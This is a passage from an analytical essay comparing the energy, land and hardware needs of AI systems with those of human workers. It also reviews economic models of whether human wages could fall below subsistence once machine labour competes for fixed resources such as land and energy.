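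Results on longer projects are mixed. More than 50 experts built the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), in which each professional task has five levels and later levels draw on experience from earlier ones. The best system cleared 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. These scores are low partly because an agent that fails a level never reaches the next. A system that passed three-quarters of the levels it reached would get about the same scores. Failing a quarter of them would still be a poor record for an employee who is supposed to be learning the job.

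Because models learn so little in use, developers improve them mainly by replacing them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, GPT-6 on September 2, GPT-6.1 on September 29 and GPT-6.2 on November 17, an average of 44 days apart, while a human career lasts 40 years. If a model like Grok 4 had 44 days to work its 1.4 billion hours, it would need about 1.3 million copies running day and night at human speed, or up to 14 million if they also had to cover the experiments behind it. Both figures are well below the 33 million agents that AI chips could soon run at once, according to Epoch AI's lower estimate. Developers can also build a new version by training an existing model a little further instead of starting again.

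### Continuous work, speed and small models

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman pointed out that an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, without sleep, schooling or retirement, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. Running machines around the clock saves hardware, floor space and the energy used in manufacturing, because one machine does the work of four that run only in office hours. It doesn't reduce the electricity needed for each task.

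People use energy during their hours off as well as at work. At 100 watts around the clock, an adult uses 438 watt-hours for each hour she works. Including her childhood raises the total to 657, and including 20 years of retirement would raise it to 876. GLM 5.2 used about 100 watt-hours for each hour of expert time it saved, including fans and cooling. If development doubles that, as OpenAI's even split suggests, the total is about 200. The person then uses three or four times as much energy as the model, whereas the two looked nearly equal when her count covered only her hours at work. The difference nearly disappears for experts who already use AI, because the model saved them much less time, which raises its total to nearly 600 watt-hours per hour saved.

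Working faster saves energy only when it comes from doing less computation. If a thousand copies of an AI finish in one hour what one copy would finish in a thousand hours, they use about the same energy, and sometimes more because they have to coordinate. Adding chips to finish a task sooner can also raise the energy it takes, as happened with the H100s in *Joules-to-GDP*. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, when Astra could keep its earlier reasoning instead of relying on notes, it worked 3.7 times as fast and also used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved under both conditions.

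Small specialised models save energy and hardware because developers can leave out abilities that a job doesn't need. A human radiologist needs energy for her whole brain and body, even if she only reads scans. But small models can fail badly on unfamiliar tasks. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC test, which consists of fixed puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's much more capable Claude Fable 5.2 scored above 97% on both.

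Where a small model is good enough, it takes few copies to make up for the energy used in training. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy for training a model with 10 billion parameters to 25 years of human life, or about 22 MWh. Spread over 100,000 hours of work, the training energy comes to 219 watt-hours per hour, which matches the figure for a person's upbringing. Fifty full-time employees work that many hours in a year. Even a very small occupation could therefore justify the energy to train its own model, though it might not have enough recorded examples to do so.

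## Physical limits on machine efficiency and growth

On some office tasks, AI systems already use about as much energy as a human body. Physics sets a minimum on the energy a calculation can take, which partly determines how much more efficient than humans these systems could become. Sunlight, land and waste heat limit how many machines the Earth can support, however efficient each one becomes.

### The least energy a calculation can take

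In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. A bit can be 0 or 1, so it has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves only one. Entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, equals k ln W for W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses. They gain it by absorbing heat, and at temperature T the heat is at least:

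energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing bits. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a peak of 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of 16-bit numbers. Each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough in theory to erase 250 million bits.

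The brain's energy per operation is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what a brain does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. Estimates based on modeling the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software. Landauer's limit gives a rough upper bound, since the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. Carlsmith put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations per second at under 10%.

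The estimate chosen decides which side looks more efficient:

| Operations per second to match a brain | Brain's energy per operation | Power H100s need | H100s' energy use relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² J | 7 W | one third |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 710 W | 36 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 71 kW | 3,600 times |

The table slightly overstates the chips' efficiency, because its figures are for chips at peak speed and exclude the rest of the server. It also doesn't directly measure energy per task, because a language model can write the same words as a person with far fewer operations.

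A machine equivalent to the brain would need fast internal communication as well as arithmetic. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compared brains and computers by how fast they pass information around a network. On that measure, the brain was 1 to 30 times as powerful as Sequoia, then the best supercomputer on the test. Sequoia could do about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make it equivalent to 20 brains in arithmetic on Carlsmith's middle estimate.

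### Transistors, wires and memory

Nearly all processors use CMOS transistor circuits. Flipping a CMOS switch takes energy roughly equal to its capacitance times the square of its voltage, and for decades engineers lowered both by making transistors smaller. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, traces the method to a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard. Halving a transistor's dimensions and voltage cuts the energy per flip to an eighth. Four times as many transistors then fit in the same area and each can flip twice as fast, so the chip does eight times the work on the same power. These gains largely stopped in the 2000s because transistors leak current when the voltage gets too low.

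*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS microprocessors can perform at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, given the energy lost in switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage. That left room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement as of 2023. By the paper's estimate, processors had already improved about a quadrillion-fold since the ENIAC of 1946.

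Even at this maximum, one operation would take about 70,000 times the energy needed to erase a bit, because a multiplication uses many switches and each needs far more than the minimum energy to work reliably despite thermal noise. That is still efficient enough to change the comparison with the brain. If a 16-bit operation takes ten times as much energy as a 4-bit one, a machine would need about 2 watts to match the brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the machine would need about 210 watts, twice what a whole human body uses.

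Moving data is the harder problem for language models. Memory built into the processor is fast but bulky, so an H100 has only 50 megabytes in its main cache and keeps another 80 gigabytes in separate packages beside it. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes, so the processor has to fetch nearly all of it from those packages. Synapses avoid this because they store information where they use it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes this way, while the largest of 170 AI systems surveyed held 288 gigabytes. Engineers can shorten the wires by putting memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, but they haven't found a way to make fast memory both small and cheap.

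Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing might avoid it. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a 0 isn't enough to work out what the input was. Losing that information uses energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without losing information. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, then runs the steps backwards until its memory is blank again.

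In a circuit of this kind, the energy lost per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. A reversible computer running at a hundredth of normal speed might waste a hundredth of the energy per operation, but it would need 100 times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. At present prices, the extra circuits would cost far more than the energy they saved. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to run. Reversible computing would start to make sense if chips became very cheap and energy stayed scarce, which is the situation in which people and machines would be competing for energy.

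### How close the brain is to the limit

If evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, machines could match it but never beat it by much. There is some reason to think it has. *Energy efficiency as a metric*, a lecture slide from 1999, put the energy of a basic biological operation at around 100 kT, or about 140 times the Landauer limit. Transistors then used about 100,000 kT, and the lecturer expected them to fall to the biological level. A switch that used much less than 100 kT would make too many errors, so cells may already be working near the practical minimum. The brain also has to carry signals over long distances, which takes energy in any material.

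But a brain is much less efficient than its smallest parts. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, one signal across a synapse takes between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A synapse stores about 4.7 bits, so multiplying 4-bit numbers is a reasonable stand-in for what it does, and at maximum CMOS efficiency that multiplication would take 130 to 1,300 times less energy. Brains also evolved under unusual constraints, since they had to be built from food, keep working while they grew, and fit through a birth canal.

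Much of the disagreement is about how much computation a synaptic signal performs. If it amounts to one multiplication, machines could become much more efficient than the brain. If reproducing it takes hundreds of operations, as the 10¹⁷ estimate would imply, the brain already does about as many operations per joule as CMOS ever could. The lower estimates seem more likely, and Carlsmith also found the arguments for them stronger, though neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

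Machines that only matched the brain's energy efficiency would still use far less energy than people. A machine that ran on the brain's 20 watts would use 20 watt-hours for each hour it worked, while an adult uses 438 watt-hours per hour worked.

### Trends in efficiency and price

According to Epoch AI, leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which doubles their efficiency every two years. If that rate has held since the H100 came out, the best chips of 2026 are nearly four times as efficient as the H100. If it continues, chip makers will reach the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS some time between 2035 and 2044, and would then need a different technology to improve efficiency further.

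Operations per watt also doesn't measure improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Better software reduces the number of operations a task needs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three estimates of how fast this is happening. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about threefold a year, after adjusting for falling hardware prices and including only open models to limit the effect of competition. These estimates are suspiciously close, given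 that Epoch AI measured training and *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models. If accurate, a threefold annual gain in software and a 1.4-fold annual gain in hardware would together cut the energy needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of about four each year.

Prices are falling much faster than that. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

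This does not mean that energy use falls 13-fold a year, because electricity is a small part of the total cost. If the $38 billion data centre lasts five years, construction costs $7.6 billion a year and operation $0.9 billion, so free electricity would lower the total by about a tenth at most. A company can also cut its prices without using less energy, by accepting a smaller profit or letting investors cover its losses. Roodman and Bye's findings fit this explanation. The price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The later rate is close to the fourfold a year that better chips and software would produce by themselves.

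Greater efficiency also does not mean that AI will use less energy in total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, so the power needed to run each year's new chips still grows by about 80%. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

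Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If halving the energy a task takes leads customers to buy three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by half. Efficiency also raises the price machine owners can afford to pay for energy, as it did for the owner of the crate-packing machine.

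### One hectare of sunlight

A hectare (10,000 square metres) in southern Europe typically receives about 2 megawatts of sunlight, or 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, the seasons and the weather. Deserts get more, and northern Europe gets about half as much. If solar panels cover half the hectare and convert 20% of the light, they produce an average of 200 kilowatts. With batteries for the night, that would run 2,000 machines at 100 watts each.

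If the same hectare were planted with grain, it would produce about 4 tonnes a year at the world average cereal yield reported by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That much grain contains roughly 13.6 million kilocalories. A person who uses 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day needs about 910,000 kilocalories a year, so the harvest could feed 15 people who ate nothing else, or 10 if a third of it were wasted. People also eat vegetables and meat, which take more land, and the world has about five people for each hectare of cropland. It therefore seems fair to estimate that a hectare can support 5 to 10 people, compared with 2,000 machines.

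The machines' advantage of 200 to 400 times comes entirely from the inefficiency of plants, since the example gives a person and a machine the same 100 watts. The food for 10 people contains only about 0.06% of the sunlight that falls on the field, while the panels capture 10%. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says this is partly because plants use only some wavelengths, burn part of what they capture to stay alive, and leave the ground bare for much of the year. If factories could turn even a tenth of the panels' electricity into food, the same hectare would feed about 200 people. Human land needs are therefore much less fixed than human energy needs.

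The 100-watt machine is also an assumption, and a generous one by today's standards. At the H100's efficiency, with the power doubled to cover the rest of the server, the hectare would support 140 brain-equivalents if each needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. It would support 14,000 if each needs 10¹³, but only one if each needs 10¹⁷, which is fewer than the number of people it could feed as farmland. None of these figures includes the land needed for mines and factories, or for people's homes and energy use beyond food.

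Solar panels don't need soil or rain, so they can go where crops can't grow. At 200 kilowatts per hectare, panels covering roughly a tenth of the Sahara could match humanity's present energy use of about 19 trillion watts. Machines would have little reason to take good farmland until they had used a lot of poor land, except where the farmland was close to a city or a power line.

### Shulman's energy budget and the waste-heat limit

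On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman did a similar calculation for the whole planet. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10% of it would give each person on Earth about a million watts, compared with 2,400 now. That could run 50,000 brain-equivalents per person at 20 watts each, or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each. If each brain-equivalent worked all year at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans already exceed, the work would cost about $44 billion per person at today's prices. But prices would collapse long before anyone could supply that much work.

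The budget is better read as a ceiling than a forecast. A million watts each for eight billion people is 8 × 10¹⁵ watts. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would need about 200 million square kilometres to supply that, more than all the land on Earth. At 40% efficiency, they would still need an area equal to two-thirds of the land. Shulman expects much of the equipment to float on the oceans, which receive most of the sunlight, but says a rich society might prefer to leave them empty. The number of minds also depends on hardware being as efficient as the brain. If one brain-equivalent takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a million watts would run about 700 of them per person at the H100's efficiency.

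Heat is the hardest limit to avoid on Earth, because nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. The planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount into space. If nuclear plants supplied Shulman's whole budget, they would add about 16 watts per square metre, about five times the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added so far. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so to shed 6.5% more heat the Earth's temperature would have to rise by about 1.6%, or 4 to 5°C. Extra water vapour in the air would probably more than double that rise.

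Solar power adds relatively little heat to Earth because most of the light a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover, so they add more in a bright desert than at sea. All of the heat from nuclear power is additional, and Shulman says that enough nuclear power would eventually boil the oceans. He expects the heat limit to push computing off the planet. The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy and more room to shed heat, and chips in orbit can send their results to Earth by radio.

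### How fast machine industry could double

Energy use would have to double about nine times from today's level to reach Shulman's ceiling. How soon that could happen depends on how quickly a fully automated industry could build a copy of itself.

Shulman calculates that an H100, which cost about $30,000, would earn its price in 300 hours if it could do the work of someone earning $100 an hour. He estimates that industrial robots that each replaced several workers would pay for themselves in well under a year. Solar panels in good locations generate the energy used to make them in about eight months, and Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month. Living things show that physics permits rapid copying, since duckweed doubles in a couple of days and some cyanobacteria in 12 hours.

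The payback figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they rely on present wages, and the millionth copy of an AI lawyer won't earn $100 an hour. They also leave out the time needed to build factories, so a machine can repay its cost in two weeks even if the factory that makes it takes three years to build. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out a problem with the biological comparison, which is that bigger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman replied that large animals are held back mainly by the effort of finding food, and that farmed chickens with unlimited feed reach an enormous size in six weeks.

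A calculation based on actual industries gives a slower but more reliable estimate. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Binder replaced human workers with robots and chips, assumed 2017 production methods, and calculated how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Binder told the research group Forethought, in *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, that roughly annual doubling holds even with heavy regulation.

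Today's economy couldn't start at that pace, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

Mining looks like the least serious bottleneck. It makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth, and miners can turn to poorer ores when the rich ones run out. Oil is an exception, since cheap reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. But even an input that makes up a small share of costs can take a long time to expand. If a mine takes ten years to open, it can delay robot production even if its output adds almost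 nothing to the price of a robot.

Chip making shows the same difficulty. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had about $70 billion in sales in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To cover the cost of that plant and equipment from one year's sales, it would have had to charge nearly two and a half times as much. Shulman thinks buyers would pay that, given how valuable the chips' work would be. He may be right, but a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and chip makers can't get more machines than it can build, whatever they pay. Growth is still fast for now, with the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubling every nine months, faster than Binder's whole economy would.

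Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types, and can't grow much faster until companies finish new factories. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. This is 30 times current output, but Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit as demand grows. Binder forecasts tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of AGI. The forecast includes machines such as robotic arms, which may be easier to make than humanoids, but meeting it would still require suppliers to expand far faster than they ever have.

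Construction depends partly on politics. Rich countries often restrict building, and they regulated nuclear power until it could hardly compete. Shulman argues that an automated economy would be different because any country that allowed it, such as the United Arab Emirates, could multiply its income a hundredfold and perhaps gain a military advantage. Binder makes nearly the same argument. It is persuasive that the growth would happen somewhere, but less persuasive about how quickly, since neither can say how long the holdouts would take to change their minds or whether the great powers might agree to slow down.

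The table shows how long each rate would take to complete nine doublings:

| Rate | Doubling time | Nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman's improved solar industry | 1 month | 9 months |
| Binder, full automation and full reinvestment | 1 year | 9 years |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | about 2 years | 18 years |
| Robot production at its present average | 3 years | 27 years |
| Human population growing at 4% a year | 18 years | about 160 years |

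Shulman's one-month doubling time depends on technology that nobody has built, so Binder's range of one to two years is the better guide to a mature automated industry, though growth would be slower in the first decade. Because growth is exponential, the choice between these estimates matters less than it might seem. Even at the robot industry's present growth rate, machines would reach the Earth's limits within about a generation. In that time, a human population growing at its fastest historical rate would less than triple.

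## Human wages when machines compete for fixed resources

If machine industry can approach the Earth's limits within a generation or so, people will eventually sell their labour alongside a far larger supply of machine labour. Some economists' models of this situation predict wages too low to live on, while others predict that wages will hold up. The predictions differ mostly because of the assumptions about land and energy.

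### How machines could push wages below subsistence

In the crate-packing example, the ratio of output to upkeep determined who could afford energy. Korinek's 2018 model gives the same result in a general form. Total output Y is:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is the amount of a fixed factor such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Human and machine labour add up, so a machine that is twice as productive as a person replaces two people. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the fixed factor as rent. Each person needs upkeep of s_h and each machine needs s_m, both in units of output.

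In a competitive market, each worker earns its marginal product:

human wage = A_h × (1−α) × (T ÷ total labour)^α

machine pay = A_m × (1−α) × (T ÷ total labour)^α

Total labour is A_h L_h + A_m L_m. The two formulas differ only in their first term, so a person earns A_h/A_m times as much as a machine. While machines earn more than their upkeep, building another one is profitable, but each addition makes land scarcer and lowers everyone's pay. Building stops when machine pay has fallen to s_m. The human wage is then s_m × A_h/A_m, and dividing by human upkeep gives:

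human wage ÷ human upkeep = (A_h/s_h) ÷ (A_m/s_m)

If machines do more work than people per unit of upkeep, people end up earning less than they need to live. Neither the amount of land nor α affects the ratio of what people earn to what they need.

Suppose α is 0.3 and a plot of land starts with 100 workers. They may be people or equally efficient machines, and each earns exactly its upkeep of 1 unit. The table shows what happens as machines improve. A machine that does the work of ten people counts as ten workers.

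| Machine efficiency relative to humans | Total labour, in human workers | Human wage | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 1 | 43 |
| 2 times | 1,008 | 0.5 | 216 |
| 10 times | 215,000 | 0.1 | 9,233 |

When machines become ten times as efficient as people, the human wage falls from subsistence level to a tenth of that, while rent rises about 215-fold. Even if all 100 original workers were people, replacing their lost wages would take only 90 units, or about 1% of the new rent.

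A real machine's upkeep includes wear and the interest on its purchase price as well as electricity. The extra costs raise the level at which human wages settle, but they don't change the argument.

If machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and human numbers both shrink towards zero in the model. Korinek gives three exceptions:

- Humans keep all the rent, and machines get only their upkeep. With machines ten times as efficient as people, the land in the example could then support about 10,000 people, compared with about 330 if there were no machines.
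- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human consumption.
- Machines need something that only human labour can produce.

AGI rules out the third exception almost by definition. The second might partly hold until machines have used up the land too poor for crops. That leaves the first, which depends on whether humans can keep what they own.

The decline in population need not involve famine. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that people now choose how many children to have. The population would shrink if enough of them decided they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for a family.

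### How long wages would take to fall

The formula gives the level at which wages settle, but not how soon they reach it. With α at 0.3, total labour has to grow about tenfold to halve wages and about 2,150-fold to cut them to a tenth. The larger increase is about 11 doublings, which would take 11 years at Binder's estimate of one doubling a year for an automated industry.

But natural resources earn far less than 30% of income today. Mining, for example, makes up 1.2% of US output, according to the economist Philip Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026). If all fixed factors together earned 5%, halving wages would take a million times as much labour. Cutting them to a tenth would take 10²⁰ times as much, more than any energy supply on Earth could power. So either wages would fall very little, or land and energy would become scarce enough to earn a much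 larger share of income. Korinek and Stiglitz show that land's share rises if other inputs are poor substitutes for it.

Better technology raises wages, but to keep them level each time labour doubles, productivity has to rise by 23% if α is 0.3, or by 3.5% if α is 0.05. Productivity in rich countries has grown by around 2% a year, so if machine labour doubled every year, wages would fall in both cases unless AI also made research much faster.

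Matthew Barnett thinks technological progress may keep wages from falling for many years. But in a January 2025 article for Epoch AI on subsistence wages, he argued that progress must eventually end because physics limits how productive anything can be. Growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, each additional machine lowers wages until they reach the cost of keeping a machine running.

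Barnett put the chance that wages crash below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These guesses allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and a period when nobody trusts AI with management. Barnett was still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, welfare payments or charity.

The physical limit supports the longer forecast only weakly, because it shows that progress must stop at some point, not that it will stop within a century. The 20-year forecast depends more on a shortage of ordinary capital. AI workers could multiply as fast as factories can make chips, while doubling the US railway network would take far longer. There would then be too many workers for the available equipment, and wages would fall even with plenty of land. But an automated industry could also build the missing equipment,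 so a wage crash caused by this shortage might not last.

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok replied to Barnett in *What about the horses* that human wages have risen even as the supply of labour has grown enormously. Other people are perfect substitutes for a human worker, yet technology and capital grew fast enough to outweigh the extra competition. Tabarrok expects AI to be even better for wages, because he thinks it would speed up technology and only partially substitute for people. The historical record is good evidence about a workforce that grows by a percent or two a year, but much weaker evidence about one that doubles annually. The claim about partial substitution doesn't apply to AGI, which would be a full substitute.

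Trammell says that in the most straightforward models wages rise after full automation, just as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But Trammell also thinks wages could fall to zero. Italians don't have to give up their land to trade with foreigners, an important difference that the comparison leaves out.

In Korinek's model, technology that helps people and machines equally can only delay the fall in human wages. Such technology raises machine pay above upkeep, so owners build more machines until machine pay falls back to its earlier level. To stop human wages from settling below subsistence, technology would have to raise output per unit of upkeep as much for humans as for machines.

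### Why wages might not fall

If machines could do every job at a twentieth of the cost, competition would make most goods about twenty times cheaper. A person whose pay fell from $20 to $1 to match the machines could then still buy about as much as before, except for goods whose price depends on something that machines can't make more of.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens if there are no such exceptions. Compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs in the model, AGI can do every kind of work, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Each worker's skill is worth a certain number of units of compute, namely the number it would take to replace her in the work that is hardest for machines to copy. If AI does all kinds of work, total output becomes:

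output = A × (units of compute + compute needed to replace all human workers)

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. A worker therefore earns A times the compute needed to replace her. Her work remains valuable because it frees that compute for other uses.

Suppose that 100 people work in this economy, that replacing each one takes 10 units of compute, and that each unit adds $5 of output an hour, so each worker earns $50 an hour. With 1,000 units of compute, people produce half the output. With 99,000, they produce 1%. As compute grows, labour's share of income tends to zero, but the wage stays at $50.

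The share might take a while to fall. If replacing a person takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, replacing eight billion people would take about 8,000 times the figure Restrepo uses for world computing capacity. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as AI computing capacity roughly has recently, it would match human labour after about nine years and be 99 times as large after another five. This could happen sooner, since language models already do some office work with far fewer operations than a brain.

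Restrepo expects some jobs to be done only by people. The model separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, which might include hospitality and crafts. Growth would stall without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually takes on all of it, though people may still do some alongside it. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, so people may keep some of that to themselves. Wages in those jobs wouldn't keep rising, because employers would switch to AI once a person cost more than the compute needed to replace them.

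The proof that total wages don't fall uses an imaginary "no-AGI zone". Suppose people earned an average of $30 an hour before AGI and now earn $20. If 1,000 of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as they did before, they would again produce $30 an hour each, while the rest of the economy would lose only the $20 an hour that each of them had been adding. Total output would rise by $10,000 an hour. But in the model, competitive markets already make output as high as possible, so the average wage can't have fallen to $20. The argument requires only that such a zone be possible.

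The result applies to total wages, so some workers can still lose badly. How suddenly they lose depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do an occupation's work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and AI suddenly gains the ability to do the work, wages in that occupation can drop overnight.

### What changes when land is scarce

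Workers in the no-AGI zone can produce what they did before only if they have the same land and energy as before, and the AGI economy may have better uses for both. Suppose that before AGI, a worker with a hectare of land produced $40 an hour, of which $30 was her wage and $10 was rent. After AGI, she adds $20 an hour to output by working outside the zone, and machines can use the hectare to produce $100 an hour. Moving her and the hectare into the zone would still yield $40 an hour, but the rest of the economy would lose $120. Because the move would lower total output, a wage of $20 is consistent with efficient markets.

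Restrepo says the logic no longer holds when the economy depends on other finite resources, because the zone has to compete for them. He adds in a footnote that a weaker version of the result still holds. The sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce factors would still rise, from $40 to $120 in the example.

Korinek's model gives the same result. If all 100 original workers in the table were people, their wages would fall from 100 units to 10 while rent rose from 43 to 9,233, so the total would rise from 143 to 9,243. The optimists and pessimists therefore agree about most of the economics, but disagree about whether fixed resources will become scarce enough to matter and whether to count rent as income for ordinary people. Restrepo counts it on the grounds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", which is true of humanity as a whole but not of every person.

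Korinek and Stiglitz made the same distinction in 2017. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes who work with capital. Adding a machine worker at first lowers wages and raises the return on capital by the same total amount. If investment then expands the capital in proportion, wages can return to their old level. But if an input is fixed, wages stay down and the owners of that input receive all the rents.

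They also found that workers can end up worse off even when production needs no fixed inputs. A worker's real wage, measured in manufactured goods, may hold steady, but if rich owners bid up land near the centre of a city, she has to pay more for housing or move further out and spend more time commuting.

Restrepo thinks that AI can lower wages only so far, partly because it would also expand the supply of land and energy. This argument is reasonable for the first decades of an automated economy but gets weaker as the economy approaches the limits set by sunlight and waste heat.

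Some people might try to live in an area without AGI. A reader commenting on the blog post *Wages under superintelligence* notes that groups such as the Amish already run largely separate economies and asks why they would stop. They could probably continue as long as they owned enough land and refused to sell it. People who rent their land would have to match what machine owners offered for it.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

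Having a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Many economists first respond to fears about AI and wages by saying that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, which is true, but the wage it brings can be very low. Suppose a machine can make either 1,000 chips or 100 meals a day, while a person can make only one chip or one meal. Each meal the machine makes means 10 fewer chips, while each meal the person makes means only one fewer, so she has the comparative advantage in cooking. If there are so many machines that some of them have to cook as well, a meal sells for 10 chips. By cooking and trading, she gets ten times as many chips as she could make herself. But her wage still buys only one meal a day, which isn't enough to live on if she needs two.

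In this example the large economy makes both goods and sets their relative price. Restrepo points out that the standard theory predicts this when one trading partner is much bigger than the other, and that comparative advantage does not require each side to specialise completely.

The theory also takes each side's resources as given. If a data centre outbids the person for the lease on her large vegetable plot, and she can then make only one meal a day instead of three, the theory still holds. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if machines need fewer resources than people to do the same work, the profitable choice is to put the resources that would have kept a person alive into more machines.

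Noah Smith republished his doctor example on Noahpinion in 2026, adding that comparative advantage protects wages only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would do this, but a shortage of energy could make it profitable to starve people to run more AI. He expects governments to prevent that.

Smith's condition roughly describes the present. Data centres cost far more to build than to run, and the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little over time. This suggests that chips are still the main constraint. But the condition will hold less well as the technology advances, because automated factories would make chips cheap long before anyone could increase the supply of sunlight.

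Smith responds to readers who expect compute to become almost free by arguing that a richer society will always find more valuable uses for it, so using AI to do a person's job will always have an opportunity cost. This is close to Restrepo's point that human work stays valuable because it saves compute. The argument shows that people would still earn a wage, but whether that wage would buy enough food depends on how valuable the land and energy needed to produce food have become in other uses.

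### Work that customers want people to do

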